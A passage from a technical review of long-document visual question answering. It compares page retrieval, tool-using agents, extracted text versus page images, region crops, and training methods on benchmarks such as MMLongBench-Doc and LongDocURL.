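| Nemotron-ColEmbed plus Scout | page images | 91.3 | 82.5 |

Image retrievers did better even on questions whose evidence contained no chart, table or figure, though by a smaller margin. *VisDocAgentBench* (2026) likewise reports that every agent it tested did better searching page images than recognised text. Scout improved results on the shorter documents but worsened them on the longer ones. In documents of more than 125 pages, it lowered Hit@5 by 22 points because it dropped evidence pages that Nemotron-ColEmbed had ranked in the top five.

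Hit@5 is a generous measure, since retrieving one page counts as a hit even when the question requires comparing two. *SimpleDoc* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure on MMLongBench-Doc and reports that ColQwen2.5 found every gold page for 70.1% of questions when it retrieved six pages and 79.2% when it retrieved ten. Better retrieval also does not always produce better answers. Nemotron-ColEmbed beat ColQwen2.5 by about 4 points on Hit@5, but Sonnet's accuracy with the two retrievers differed by no more than a tenth of a point on both benchmarks.

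To find out how many pages to send, Ak and colleagues varied k while keeping ColQwen2.5 as the retriever. This was a separate run, so some scores differ slightly from those above.

| Benchmark and reader | 2 pages | 5 | 10 | 20 | Every page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc, Sonnet 4.5 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 47.7 |
| MMLongBench-Doc, Qwen3.5-9B | 50.0 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 55.9 |
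| MMLongBench-Doc, Qwen3.5-27B | 52.3 | 56.5 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 58.8 |
| LongDocURL, Sonnet 4.5 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 62.8 | 36.0 |
| LongDocURL, Qwen3.5-9B | 58.5 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 59.2 |

Accuracy rises until about ten retrieved pages and then levels off. Sonnet's decline at twenty pages, 0.6 points on one benchmark and 1.6 on the other, is too small to show that the extra pages hurt accuracy. It is clearer that pages eleven to twenty roughly doubled the cost without improving accuracy. For the Qwen models on MMLongBench-Doc, reading the whole document scored within a point of the best setting.

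The flat stretch probably occurs because losses from distraction offset the gains from extra evidence. The distraction test in *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* gave much the same result on LongDocURL as on MMLongBench-Doc. Adding three unneeded pages lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 77.2% to 68.5% on LongDocURL questions with one gold page. On MMLongBench-Doc, pages that barely resembled the question did almost as much net damage as close matches, so ranking the surplus pages better would not remove the problem.

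The best number of pages to retrieve also depends on the model that reads them. In *Capability-Routed Visual Retrieval and Evidence Threading for Long-Context Document Question Answering* (2026), a pipeline built on the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best with three pages and slightly worse with eight.

### Why the original PDF failed on long documents

On LongDocURL, Sonnet's accuracy with the original PDF fell from 57.4% on documents of 50 to 75 pages to 14.8% on documents of 125 to 150 pages. Most of the fall came from failed requests rather than from the model's difficulty with long documents. Large files exceeded the limits of the Claude service, and the researchers scored each failed request as zero. The failure rate was 8% in the shortest group and 68% in the longest.

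When a request succeeded, accuracy was 62.4% in the shortest group and 46.7% in the longest. The overall scores follow from these figures:

- shortest documents: 0.92 × 62.4% = 57.4%
- longest documents: 0.32 × 46.7% ≈ 14.9%

Among completed requests, accuracy fell by 15.7 points instead of 42.6. Even this smaller drop is uncertain, because the longest group had only roughly 90 completed questions and the service shrinks page images to fit some long files. A failed request returns no answer, so it is not a hallucination.

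This removes the most striking argument for retrieval. In the shortest length group, accuracy was 62.4% on completed PDF requests and 64.3% with five pages retrieved by ColQwen2.5. On MMLongBench-Doc, where no PDF request failed, the original PDF and the best retrieval were level. Retrieval still has two advantages: it used about a twentieth of the tokens on LongDocURL, and its accuracy was steady, staying between 62.9% and 65.3% in all four length groups with ColQwen2.5.

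The failures are also specific to one service and model. Anthropic's *PDF support* documentation now lists a limit of 600 pages per request, or 100 for models with a 200,000-token context window. The longest LongDocURL document has 149 pages, so a model with a larger window could take it whole if the request stayed under the separate 32-megabyte limit.

Sonnet also had trouble when given images of every page. It scored 44.4% on LongDocURL documents of fewer than 100 pages and 20.4% on longer ones, where the researchers had to pack several pages into each image. They then split the long documents into chunks of at most 100 pages, asked the model the question about each chunk and had it merge the answers. The score was no better, at 19.3%, and they concluded that most of the loss is inherent in reading whole documents of this length as images.

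Their own results for Qwen3.5-9B contradict that. It ran on local machines without the page cap, received every page separately, and lost only about 4 points between the shortest and longest groups. The more likely cause is Sonnet 4.5, or the step that merges answers from chunks, most of which do not contain the evidence. Some other models do lose more as length increases. *InSight-doc* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL fell from 70.5% to 63.9% on LongDocURL when the researchers removed the page cap, although the same change made much less difference on MMLongBench-Doc.

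### The agent with six tools

A fixed pipeline decides what the reader sees before the reader has seen anything. The Amazon agent lets the model decide as it goes. Before any questions arrive, a program called MinerU analyses the layout of the PDF and builds a catalog of its sections, figures and tables. The model receives the catalog with the question and can then use six tools:

- `get_catalog` shows the catalog again.
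- `search_text` runs a BM25 search and returns page numbers with short excerpts.
- `read_pages` opens chosen pages as images, at one of two resolutions.
- `get_figure` returns a cropped figure with its caption.
- `get_table` returns a cropped table with its caption and a text version that keeps the cells separate.
- `finish` submits the answer.

In an invented example, the model is asked by how many percentage points the renewable share of electricity rose between 2022 and 2024, according to a 90-page sustainability report. It might first search for "renewable electricity share" and get back pages 12, 41 and 58. The catalog lists a table of energy sources on page 58, so the model requests that table and reads 46% for 2022 and 61% for 2024. It then calls `finish` with "15 percentage points". If the table had stopped at 2023, the model could have searched again or opened page 41.

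That makes two tool calls before the answer, which was also the median in Sonnet's run on MMLongBench-Doc. The limit was eight, and Sonnet made three or fewer on 76% of questions. For questions about tables, Sonnet used the table tool 51% of the time.

The agent's advantage on MMLongBench-Doc depended heavily on the model running it.

| Reader | Every page as images | Five retrieved pages | Agent |
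|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 52.6 | 55.1 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.8 | 56.5 | 61.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 47.7 | 53.3 | 62.5 |

The 27B retrieval score comes from the run with ColQwen2.5, and the others come from the pipeline with Scout. The two smaller models did worse as agents than when they were given pages directly. The 4B model also used the most tokens as an agent, 77,000 per question, because it often kept calling `finish` after it had answered.

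On LongDocURL, the small agents' apparent lead over retrieval comes from a comparison that uses Scout, which did badly on long documents. With five pages retrieved by ColQwen2.5, the 9B model scored 60.5%, the same as its agent. Sonnet's agent beat the best retrieval pipeline by 1.5 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A larger token budget doesn't fully explain Sonnet's gain on MMLongBench-Doc, because with 20 retrieved pages Sonnet received more tokens than the agent used and still scored 11.6 points lower. But the agent also had inputs that the retrieval pipelines lacked, especially the text version of each table, which VELD-QA's transcription experiments suggest is useful on its own. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from searching. The researchers also ran it with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on,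 Qwen3.5-9B scored 62.3% from images of every page, level with the Sonnet agent, but the researchers did not test the agent with reasoning on.

A stronger model may benefit less from an agent. In *D2-ScaleAgent*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an agent with a checking step that determines whether it looks for more pages or reads the current ones more closely. With GPT-4o, the agent reached 52.0% accuracy on MMLongBench-Doc, compared with 43.7% when the model was given the whole document. With the newer Gemini 3 Flash, the agent reached 63.0%, compared with 65.0% for the whole document, and it was also a point behind on LongDocURL.

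This seems to conflict with the Amazon result, where the agent helped only the larger models. Both results could hold if a model must be good enough to use the tools but gains most from them when it reads whole documents poorly. Sonnet 4.5 met both conditions, and its reading was poor enough that it scored lower than even Qwen3.5-4B when given images of every page.

### An estimate for unanswerable questions

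The study gives no separate scores for unanswerable questions in its main results or appendices, although they make up about a fifth of MMLongBench-Doc. They can be estimated from its breakdown by type of evidence. The Sonnet agent beat retrieval of five pages by between 0.5 and 6.9 points on questions about text, layout, charts, tables and figures, but by 9.2 points overall. Unanswerable questions have no evidence type, so they probably account for the rest of the lead, which would put the agent about 20 points ahead on them. This estimate is rough because some questions count under several types.

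The same reasoning explains most of the surprising gap between Qwen3.5-9B and Sonnet when both received every page. Qwen scored 8.2 points higher overall, but the two were within 5 points of each other on every type of evidence, and Sonnet was ahead on two of the five. Sonnet seems to have hallucinated answers to many more of the unanswerable questions, but it was probably not much worse at reading the pages.

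### How SimpleDoc searches again

SimpleDoc was the only system that clearly beat plain retrieval in the VELD-QA comparison, and it gives the model fewer choices than the Amazon agent does. Jain and colleagues index every page twice, as image vectors and as a short summary written by a vision-language model. The system then processes each question in a loop.

1. ColQwen2.5 shortlists 10 or 30 pages by image similarity.
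2. A language model reads the summaries of those pages, keeps the relevant ones and writes a short overview of how the document relates to the question.
3. The reader receives the images and text of the kept pages, along with the overview. It answers, declares the question unanswerable, or writes notes and a new query.
4. If there is a new query, the search runs again and the notes carry over. After a set number of rounds without an answer, the system marks the question as unanswerable.

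In one example, the question is which temperature setting gives the highest alignment score. The first search returns pages 6, 13 and 14, which describe the experiment and its metrics but give no scores. With only these pages, the reader would have to guess or decline to answer. It identifies the missing scores and requests a table comparing them across temperatures. The second search returns page 7, where the table shows that a temperature of 0.1 scored highest, at 85.9.

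Such rescues are less common than the design suggests. On MMLongBench-Doc, accuracy rose only from 58.6% after one round to 59.6% after three. Widening the shortlist from 2 pages to 30 raised it more, from 56.7% to 60.6%, while the reader still received only 3.5 pages on average. Most of the benefit therefore comes from retrieving many pages and then discarding most of them. About half of SimpleDoc's 18-point lead over a single-search system with the same reader comes from unanswerable questions, on which it scored 67.4% against 22.5%. When Ak and colleagues ran SimpleDoc with Sonnet 4.5 under the official scorer, it reached 60.8%, a statistical tie with their own agent.

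An agent still needs to read documents closely, however much it searches. *Locate, Judge, Read* (2026) tests agents that search across many documents and reports that removing the close-reading component lowered the answer score by 3.8 points. The loss was larger, 6.5 points, on questions where the right document was already the top search result.

A correct answer also does not prove that the system used the document correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe a question about the sizes of two population groups that required combining figures from pages 3 and 22. A retrieval system found both pages but compared percentages without working out the group sizes, and its answer was correct by luck. Checking whether it had retrieved the right pages would not have caught the error.

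### Sending less than a page

If surplus pages distract a reader, irrelevant parts of the right page might too. *RegionRAG* (2025) introduced a retrieval step that selects regions of a page instead of the whole page. *When Visually Rich Documents Meet Multi-Vector Retrieval for Region-level Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea in a system called MV-VisRAG. RegionRAG scores small patches, then groups the best ones into regions. MV-VisRAG first divides the page into regions by merging nearby lines of text and attaching any figure that overlaps them. It then produces one vector for each region and one for the whole page.

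Late interaction then serves a second purpose. Each word of the question gives its score to the region that matches it best, and a region's contribution is the sum of the scores it receives:

contribution(region j) = Σ sᵢ, over the question words i whose best match is region j

In the solar-capacity example, the chart title on page 12 would receive 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 and the axis 0.9. The full method also shares out a small part of the whole-page vector's score. The system keeps up to five regions from each of the top three pages, removes the empty space between them and sends the resulting images to the reader.

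This reduced the number of image tokens by 43% to 62% compared with full pages. On three of five test sets, answer scores stayed within 0.3 points of those for full pages. Scores fell by 1.8 points on DocVQA and 3.5 on DUDE, mostly because of questions that ask for a number from a table. On those questions the losses were 4.8 and 8.3 points, since a crop can keep the number but cut off its row or column heading. Such errors are awkward for grounding because the model can copy a figure exactly as printed but attach it to the wrong year or subsidiary.

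Answers also depend on where the crop falls. When Yuan and colleagues randomly shifted the region boundaries by 10% on InfoVQA, a set of infographics, retrieval barely changed but the answer score fell from 69.3 to 59.8. Enlarging each crop by 10% on every side brought the score back to 69.1 but used about 19% more image tokens. These tests used a small reader, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and searched pools of separate pages, so they don't show how region retrieval would handle a comparison spread across one long report.

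## Whether models use the visual evidence they are given: text, page images and both

*Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) compares extracted text with page images. The researchers gave four models the same pages as images, as extracted text, or as text followed by images, and kept the prompt, judge and scoring fixed. They work at the software company ServiceNow, whose own recognition software extracted the text.

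Each model received either the gold pages or the full document, without a retriever. The questions came from MMLongBench-Doc and from ServiceNow's internal support articles, which have a median length of four pages and contain many screenshots. Requests could hold at most 50 page images, so the main results cover only documents of 50 pages or fewer, which account for 798 of the 1,091 MMLongBench-Doc questions and nearly all of the 5,169 support questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

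| Pages supplied | Text | Images | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc, gold pages | 56.4 | 65.9 | 65.5 |
| MMLongBench-Doc, full document | 57.1 | 65.6 | 64.2 |
| Support articles, gold pages | 61.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Support articles, full document | 63.0 | 69.8 | 72.3 |

### Gold pages against the full document

With page images as input, perfect page selection raised scores on MMLongBench-Doc by only 0.3 points. Results for individual models ranged from a gain of 2.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to a loss of 1.9 for GPT-5.4. With text input, the models did slightly better on the full document than on the gold pages alone, perhaps because neighbouring pages supplied context that the annotators had not marked.

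This is some evidence against the idea that retrieval improves accuracy by removing distractions, since no real retriever selects pages as well as an annotator. But the documents were short, and in VELD-QA, where many were much longer, the strongest models scored 2 to 5 points higher with gold pages than with every page. MMLongBench-Doc's unanswerable questions also make the comparison less clear, because they have no gold pages.

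Averaged over both collections, answering 100 questions still cost less with images of the gold pages ($0.91) than with images of the full document ($2.78).

Retrieval can help more once a document exceeds the image limit. When Pottanigari and colleagues included longer documents, the models still received at most 50 page images. Accuracy with images fell to about 42% on documents of 100 to 150 pages, while accuracy with text, which had no such limit, stayed near 58%. Across all documents, accuracy was 2.4 to 7.1 points higher with gold-page images than with full-document images, depending on the model. Most of that difference comes from pages the models never received, as with the failed PDF requests in the Amazon study.

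### Text and images succeed on different questions

Images did better on average, but models answered some questions correctly only when given text. On 19% to 25% of questions, depending on the model, collection and pages supplied, models answered correctly with exactly one of the two forms.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given full MMLongBench-Doc documents as either text or page images, it answered 21.2% of questions correctly from only one of the two forms, and its score was 6.3 points higher with images. So it answered roughly 14% of questions correctly only from images and roughly 7% only from text. Always choosing the better form for each question would raise the score from 69% with images to about 76%. That is an upper limit, and some of the 21.2% may reflect ordinary variation between runs.

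Choosing between text and images in advance was hard, because a question's wording is often not enough to tell whether the answer is in a paragraph or a chart. The researchers trained a simple classifier to make the choice from the words of the question. On documents it had not seen, its choices scored 66.2%, compared with 63.6% for always using text and 67.7% for always using images. It cut the median response time to 3.1 seconds, from 4.4 seconds with images.

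The study measures correctness, and its error labels don't reliably show how many errors are hallucinations. One label, for answering an unanswerable question, seems to count them. The judge applied it to 36% to 53% of errors on MMLongBench-Doc, but also to 5% to 18% of errors on full support articles, a collection for which the study lists no unanswerable questions. In that collection, the label was most common when models had only text. The judge may have been using it for models that declined to answer because the text lacked a screenshot, which is nearly the opposite of a hallucination.

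### Why text scored lower

Models can do worse with text because the evidence is visual, such as the slope of a line or the position of a button, or because the software misread words on the page. Pottanigari and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these two causes.

Their software recovered 97% of the words in one public test set, 88% in a set of receipts and 82% in a set of noisy scanned forms, more than the four other systems they tried. But this measure ignores the order and position of words, so software that read every cell of a table but jumbled the rows would get a perfect score.

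Xia and colleagues give a better idea of how much extraction errors can lower scores, because their documents had an exact text layer for comparison. On questions about a single passage, adding recognised text to the page images raised the score of their smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, from 35.0% to 50.6%, while adding the exact text raised it to 69.1%. On average, the best matching block of recognised text contained only 76% of the words in the evidence. Imperfect extraction therefore lost more than half of the possible gain, even though the evidence was prose. ServiceNow's software may well be better, but this result makes it hard to attribute the whole 9-point gap between text and images to lost visual content.

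Labels that mark a question as "visual" can also mislead. Annotators marked 93.6% of the support questions as needing visual evidence, at least in part, yet the models answered more than 60% of all the support questions correctly from text. A screenshot of a settings menu, for example, is an image, but software can read the words in it. *PILAR* (2026), which presents a system for searching collections of documents, reports a similar audit in which the recognised text contained the answers to about 74% of the questions classed as visual.

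In *PILAR*, the gold pages worked better as text than as images, even on the visual questions, and adding images to the text did not help. ServiceNow found the reverse. Part of the difference is probably that a model that reads images well needs the text less, since *PILAR* used Qwen3-VL-8B and ServiceNow used large commercial models. Within the Qwen3-VL family, Xia and colleagues found that the gain from adding exact text on single-passage questions fell from 36 points with the 2-billion-parameter model to 23 with the 8-billion one.

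### Whether added text displaces the images

Supplying both text and images did not consistently combine the strengths of each. On the gold pages of support articles, adding text to images raised the two GPT models' accuracy by about 5 points. On full MMLongBench-Doc documents, however, adding text lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 69.0% to 62.3%, close to its score with text alone (62.8%). The other three models' scores changed by less than a point.

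Gemini's score with both text and images matched its text-only score, which suggests that it answered from the text and made little use of the images. Adding text to the images changed the outcome on 16% of questions, which implies that about 11% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. But the matching scores could come from different sets of correct answers, and the study doesn't report how often the combined input and text alone led to the same result.

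The results on the support articles are evidence against a general preference for text. These articles are full of screenshots, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored more than 9 points higher on them with images than with text, so neglecting the images should have lowered its score. But it scored 72.8% on the full articles both with and without the added text. On MMLongBench-Doc, adding text lowered its score by only 2 points when it received just the gold pages. The large drop occurred only when the input was long, which suggests that the cause is length, or length combined with input order, more than the text itself. Reversing the order or adding unrelated text of the same length would help identify the cause.

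#### When text and image conflict

A more direct test is to make the text contradict the image. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) paired images with short false descriptions, written by GPT-4o to support a wrong answer. They warned the models in the prompt that the text might contain errors. The table shows results for four of their ten models on DocVQA, a set of questions about single document pages. The last column covers questions that a model answered one way from the image alone and another way from the text alone. It shows how often the model chose the text-based answer over the image-based one when it had both.

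| Model | Accuracy, image only (%) | Accuracy with false text (%) | Followed the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0 | 84.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 73.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5 | 57.5 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.6 | 10.0 | 87.8 |

Qwen2-VL-7B was the most accurate of the four models without the false text, but its accuracy fell 33 points when the false text was added, so being good at reading a page gives little protection. The bias toward text was worse when the text came before the image, which is the order ServiceNow used. Telling a model to focus on the image helped only slightly.

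These models are now old, and the false descriptions were short statements that directly answered the question, unlike a page of extracted text. Extracted text normally matches the page, apart from recognition errors. But if an error turns 12% into 21%, a model that relies on the text will report 21%, even though the page image it was also given shows 12%.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), a later paper, tested models with evidence that conflicted with their memory and found that they often favored images over text. The preference changed with input order, dataset and model family, so it is doubtful that models have a fixed preference for text.

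Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, explain such reversals by separating the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives to text and to images. In an invented example, a model weights images twice as heavily as text. A blurred chart supports "12%" with strength 1, and clear but wrong text supports "21%" with strength 3. The weighted totals are 2 and 3, so the model answers "21%" even though it gives images more weight. If a sharper image raised the chart's strength to 2, its weighted total would be 4 and the model would answer "12%". On this account, researchers cannot infer a bias towards text just because a model follows the text, since the image may have been hard to read.

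#### Text that helps and text that hurts

Adding extracted text that agrees with the page image can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the kind of evidence a question needs. Xia and colleagues gave their 2-billion-parameter model 16 retrieved pages from MMLongBench-Doc as images, with and without extracted text. The text raised accuracy by 8.5 points on questions whose evidence was prose and lowered it by 4.6 points on questions about charts and figures. The two effects nearly cancelled in the average over all answerable questions with marked evidence, which rose by 0.4 points.

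They also tried adding text from a different document, and it made no detectable difference. They conclude that relevant text about a chart hurts performance because it lists the chart's numbers without its structure. This is plausible, but they tested unrelated text on questions about prose, so the result does not show whether unrelated text would also hurt performance on chart questions.

Bias towards text can also occur earlier, during retrieval. *Chaos in the Text* (2026) reports that when a collection mixes text documents and image documents, retrievers tend to rank irrelevant text above highly relevant images. The model answering the question then never receives the image. Most of the long-document systems described so far avoid this problem because their retrievers compare only page images.

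### Legible pages and selected text

A model may also miss visual evidence because the system shrank the page. *Loud and Clear* (Jo, Jang and Mo, 2026) measured this by giving one reader model the correct pages for 1,623 questions from SciEGQA, a benchmark with marked evidence regions. Accuracy rose from 65.7% to 81.0% as the limit on image tokens rose from 1,000 to 32,000 per question. The reader had the same correct pages throughout, so perfect retrieval would not have recovered any of those 15 points. Five earlier retrieval methods would have supplied about 700 to 2,700 image tokens per question.

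Part of the gain came from finer detail in the images. But accuracy also rose when the researchers enlarged pages they had already shrunk, which restores no lost detail. The reader model seems to use the same information better when it is spread over more tokens.

Jo and colleagues then fixed the total at 16,000 tokens and tried different ways to make the evidence stand out. They chose the relevant regions using the annotated evidence. The table shows accuracy in percent on SciEGQA and on ViDoRe-v3, a second benchmark.

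| Input to the reader | SciEGQA | ViDoRe-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full page images | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| Page images with everything else whited out | 82.0 | 56.1 |
| Page images plus image crops of the regions | 83.7 | 52.6 |
| Recognised text of the regions alone | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| Page images plus recognised text of the regions | 82.9 | 56.1 |

Adding the text of the relevant regions helped on both benchmarks, even though it used tokens that could have gone to the images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that text generally displaces visual evidence. ServiceNow's combined input put the text of the whole document before the images, whereas here the text covered only the relevant regions. The difference suggests supplying high-resolution images of the retrieved pages along with text from the relevant regions.

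Jo and colleagues built a system on this principle that uses the retriever's scores to choose regions automatically. It scored 8.9 points higher on SciEGQA, 3.1 higher on ViDoRe-v3 and 4.2 higher on MMLongBench-Doc than the same retriever and reader without the changes.

Sharper page images will not fix every error, because a model can read a passage and still fail to use it. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) examined 300 errors that appeared when researchers changed how a model received an image. In 59.3% of them, the model could transcribe the needed text in full when guided to read it.

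### Training with distracting pages

In *M-LongDoc*, Chia, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained the reader model to cope with irrelevant pages instead of changing its input. Their benchmark has 851 questions on 180 documents (research papers, company reports and product manuals) that average 211 pages. Each question calls for an explanation of about a paragraph, based on evidence from a single page.

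The training, which they call retrieval-aware tuning, works as follows.

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro writes a question about the text, a table or a figure on one page of a training document. The same model checks the question and writes an answer from that page.
2. The training input combines the question with pages retrieved from the document, so that the evidence page typically appears among distracting ones.
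3. The reader, Qwen2-VL-7B, learns to produce the written answer from this mixture.

The training set had 10,070 questions about 300 documents, none of which appeared in the benchmark. In the test, the reader received the five pages that ColPali ranked highest. Three model judges received the evidence page and scored each answer for correctness from 1 to 5.

Tuning raised the average score by a little under 5%, from 3.84 to 4.02. The gains were 0.23 on text questions, 0.17 on figures and 0.15 on tables. The three commercial models scored about 4.5 without any tuning.

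The comparison doesn't show that the distracting pages caused the improvement, because the only baseline is the untuned model. Training on 10,000 good answers might have helped even with the evidence pages alone. The three models that judged the answers also wrote the training questions and answers, so part of the gain could come from learning to answer in a style those models score highly. The judges' scores correlated closely with a human's (0.89) on 100 questions, but the answers in that check came from untuned models.

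A test that varied the number of pages gives some support to the distraction account. On table questions from a sample of 100, the untuned model's score fell from 3.46 with five pages to 3.19 with ten, while the tuned model's score stayed level, at 3.80 and 3.79. But tuning also raised the score on figure questions from 3.25 to 3.74 when the model received a single page, a larger gain than with five or ten. Resistance to extra pages can't explain that gain, so the model must also have become better at reading or explaining figures.

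The same study shows that images can affect a model's answers even when it also has the text. Models normally received extracted text plus separate images of the tables and figures. Without those images, the untuned model's score fell on questions about figures and tables but rose from 4.08 to 4.22 on text questions. The images had apparently interfered slightly when the answer was in prose.

It is still partly unclear whether the tuned model is more faithful. The judges compared each explanation with the evidence page, so an invented detail should lower the score even if the main point is right. This is closer to a grounding check than matching a short reference answer. But the score also reflects completeness and relevance, so a fuller answer can score higher even if it contains at least as many unsupported claims.

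In one example, tuning corrected a hallucination. Asked which method scored highest in an experiment, the untuned model named "Cosine", a method the experiment did not include. It probably took the word from elsewhere in the retrieved pages. The tuned model correctly named the affine method and gave its scores. Chia and colleagues do not count how often such corrections occurred. The benchmark also has no unanswerable questions, so it cannot show whether tuning made the model more likely to invent an answer.

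### Recording the evidence before reasoning

In *VisRAG2.0*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write down what it finds on each page before it answers. Their system, EVisRAG, retrieves three page images, then writes a description of them, the relevant evidence from each page (or "no relevant information"), its reasoning from that evidence, and an answer. If the evidence falls short, it should answer "insufficient to answer".

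One example question is how many major languages there are in the country that governs mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. The first slide identifies the country, the second lists its languages, and the third is about Afghanistan. EVisRAG recorded the relevant facts from the first two slides, marked the third as irrelevant and counted eight languages. Another model given the same slides found the list but counted seven. EVisRAG's written record also lets a user check each step against a slide.

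#### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the model imitates worked examples. Sun and colleagues took 30,000 questions from ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and InfoVQA, and retrieved between one and five images for each. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the four-part outputs. The researchers kept only the 60,000 examples with a correct answer and the correct evidence pages.

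The second stage uses reinforcement learning on 4,000 harder examples. The model produces several outputs for each question, three rewards determine their scores, and the training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely.

- The format reward is 1 if the four parts appear in the right order and 0 otherwise.
- The perception reward compares the recorded evidence with evidence from the larger model's examples. For a relevant page, it measures the overlap in words. For an irrelevant page, the model earns credit only for writing "no relevant information".
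- The derivation reward measures the overlap between the final answer and the reference. If the retrieved pages lack the evidence, the reference is "insufficient to answer".

The perception reward is an average over pages that gives relevant pages more weight. Suppose a relevant page has a weight of 2 and an irrelevant page a weight of 1, and the model reads one relevant page and two irrelevant ones. It scores 0.8 on the relevant page because its record overlaps the reference by that amount. It scores 1 for correctly dismissing one irrelevant page and 0 for finding false evidence on the other. The reward is (2 × 0.8 + 1 + 0) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.65.

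In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, one combined score applies to the whole output. A model that misread a chart but guessed the answer would get credit for the misreading too. Sun and colleagues apply the perception reward only to the description and the evidence records, and the derivation reward only to the reasoning and the answer. The format reward applies to everything. For each token, the training then uses the average of the rewards that apply to it, compared with the other outputs for the same question:

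advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the token more likely in future.

#### What produced the gain

Sun and colleagues tested EVisRAG on five question sets, including three it had not trained on. It averaged 75.5%, compared with 54.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they started from. The best other retrieval system built on that model reached 63.9%, and the best general reasoning model reached 69.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model of similar size, reached 72.7% without this training, so the 21-point gain over Qwen2.5-VL-7B overstates what the method would add today.

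Versions trained in different ways show where the gain came from. The figures for the trained versions are averages over five runs.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training | 54.2 |
| Trained to reason and then answer | 67.1 |
| Trained to record evidence first | 69.9 |
| The same, with the perception reward applied to the whole output | 70.9 |
| The same, with each reward limited to its own part | 74.9 |

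More than half of the improvement came from training the model to reason in the usual way. Recording the evidence added 2.8 points, and limiting each reward to its own part added 4.0. The perception reward alone added 1.0 point, which is within the variation between runs.

Prompting a model for the record can help even without training. A prompt that described the four parts raised the original model's score from 54.2% to 62.4%. The same prompt raised another model, InternVL3-8B, by an average of 2.8 points but lowered its InfoVQA score by 4.2 points.

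#### Accuracy or faithfulness

This accuracy measure is stricter than most. The model must answer correctly when the three retrieved pages include all the evidence pages and decline when they don't, and GPT-5 judges whether it declined. A correct guess from incomplete pages counts as an error, so a higher score partly reflects faithfulness.

On ChartQA, the retriever found the evidence for 59.4% of the questions. Before training, the model's overall accuracy was 56.3%. Correct answers from pages containing the evidence accounted for 24.3 points of that, so the other 32.0 points must have come from correctly declining to answer when the evidence was missing.

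After training, accuracy was 77.3%. Declining every question with missing evidence would account for only 40.6 of those percentage points, so better abstention contributed at most 8.6 of the 21 points gained. At least 12.3 points came from answering more questions correctly when the evidence was there. On this benchmark, the training mainly improved how the model used the pages it had.

The untrained model's errors on those pages, 35.0% of all questions, very probably include needless refusals as well as invented answers, though Sun and colleagues describe them as a strong tendency to hallucinate. The errors and the correct answers (24.3%) add up to every question with evidence present, so any refusals must have been counted as errors. The model declined most questions whose evidence was missing, so it very probably declined some of these too. If so, the drop in errors after training does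 not measure hallucination alone.

The paper also measures grounding as the share of the model's attention (its internal weighting of inputs) that falls inside evidence boxes drawn by people. EVisRAG had the highest share among the models compared. This is consistent with EVisRAG making better use of the evidence, but a model can attend to the right table and still read the wrong value from it, as the misread tables on VELD-QA's gold pages suggest.

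Checking the written evidence records against the pages would be a more direct test, because a record can itself contain a hallucination, and an answer that follows faithfully from a false record is still ungrounded. The researchers checked 100 of the training examples this way and found no noticeable problems, but those examples came from the larger model. For EVisRAG's own outputs, they present individual cases but don't report how often the recorded evidence appears on the page.

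## Answering when the evidence is missing: VRD-UQA and Double-Bench

EVisRAG's training rewarded the model for declining to answer when the retrieved pages lacked the evidence. The evidence can be missing because the document never gives the answer or because the retriever didn't select the page that does.

The reader model often can't tell these cases apart, because in both it receives a question and a few pages that don't answer it. Suppose someone asks how much water a company used in 2024. If the company's report never gives the figure, "the report does not give this figure" is a correct and useful reply. If the figure is on page 61 and the retriever returned pages 12, 30 and 44, the same reply is false and is a hallucination about the document. The model can safely write only that the pages it received don't contain the figure.

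### Unanswerable questions in MMLongBench-Doc

*MMLongBench-Doc* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024) includes questions that have no answer in the document, to measure hallucination and make shortcuts less rewarding. These make up 223 of its 1,082 questions (20.6%).

GPT-4o reduces the model's free-form reply to a short answer, which a set of rules then compares with the reference. On an unanswerable question, the model gets credit only if it declines to answer. Ma and colleagues report accuracy over all questions and an F1 score that treats the answerable questions as the positive class. F1 is usually defined as 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's attempted answers that are right and R is the share of answerable questions it gets right.

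A system that declined every question would score 20.6% on accuracy but zero on F1. Its accuracy would be higher than that of 11 of the 14 vision-language models in the original tests, including Claude 3 Opus at 17.4%.

Two of the stronger models in those tests had opposite tendencies. The table shows their scores, in percent, when they received every page as an image.

| Model | One evidence page | Several evidence pages | Unanswerable | Accuracy | F1 |
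|---|---|---|---|---|---|
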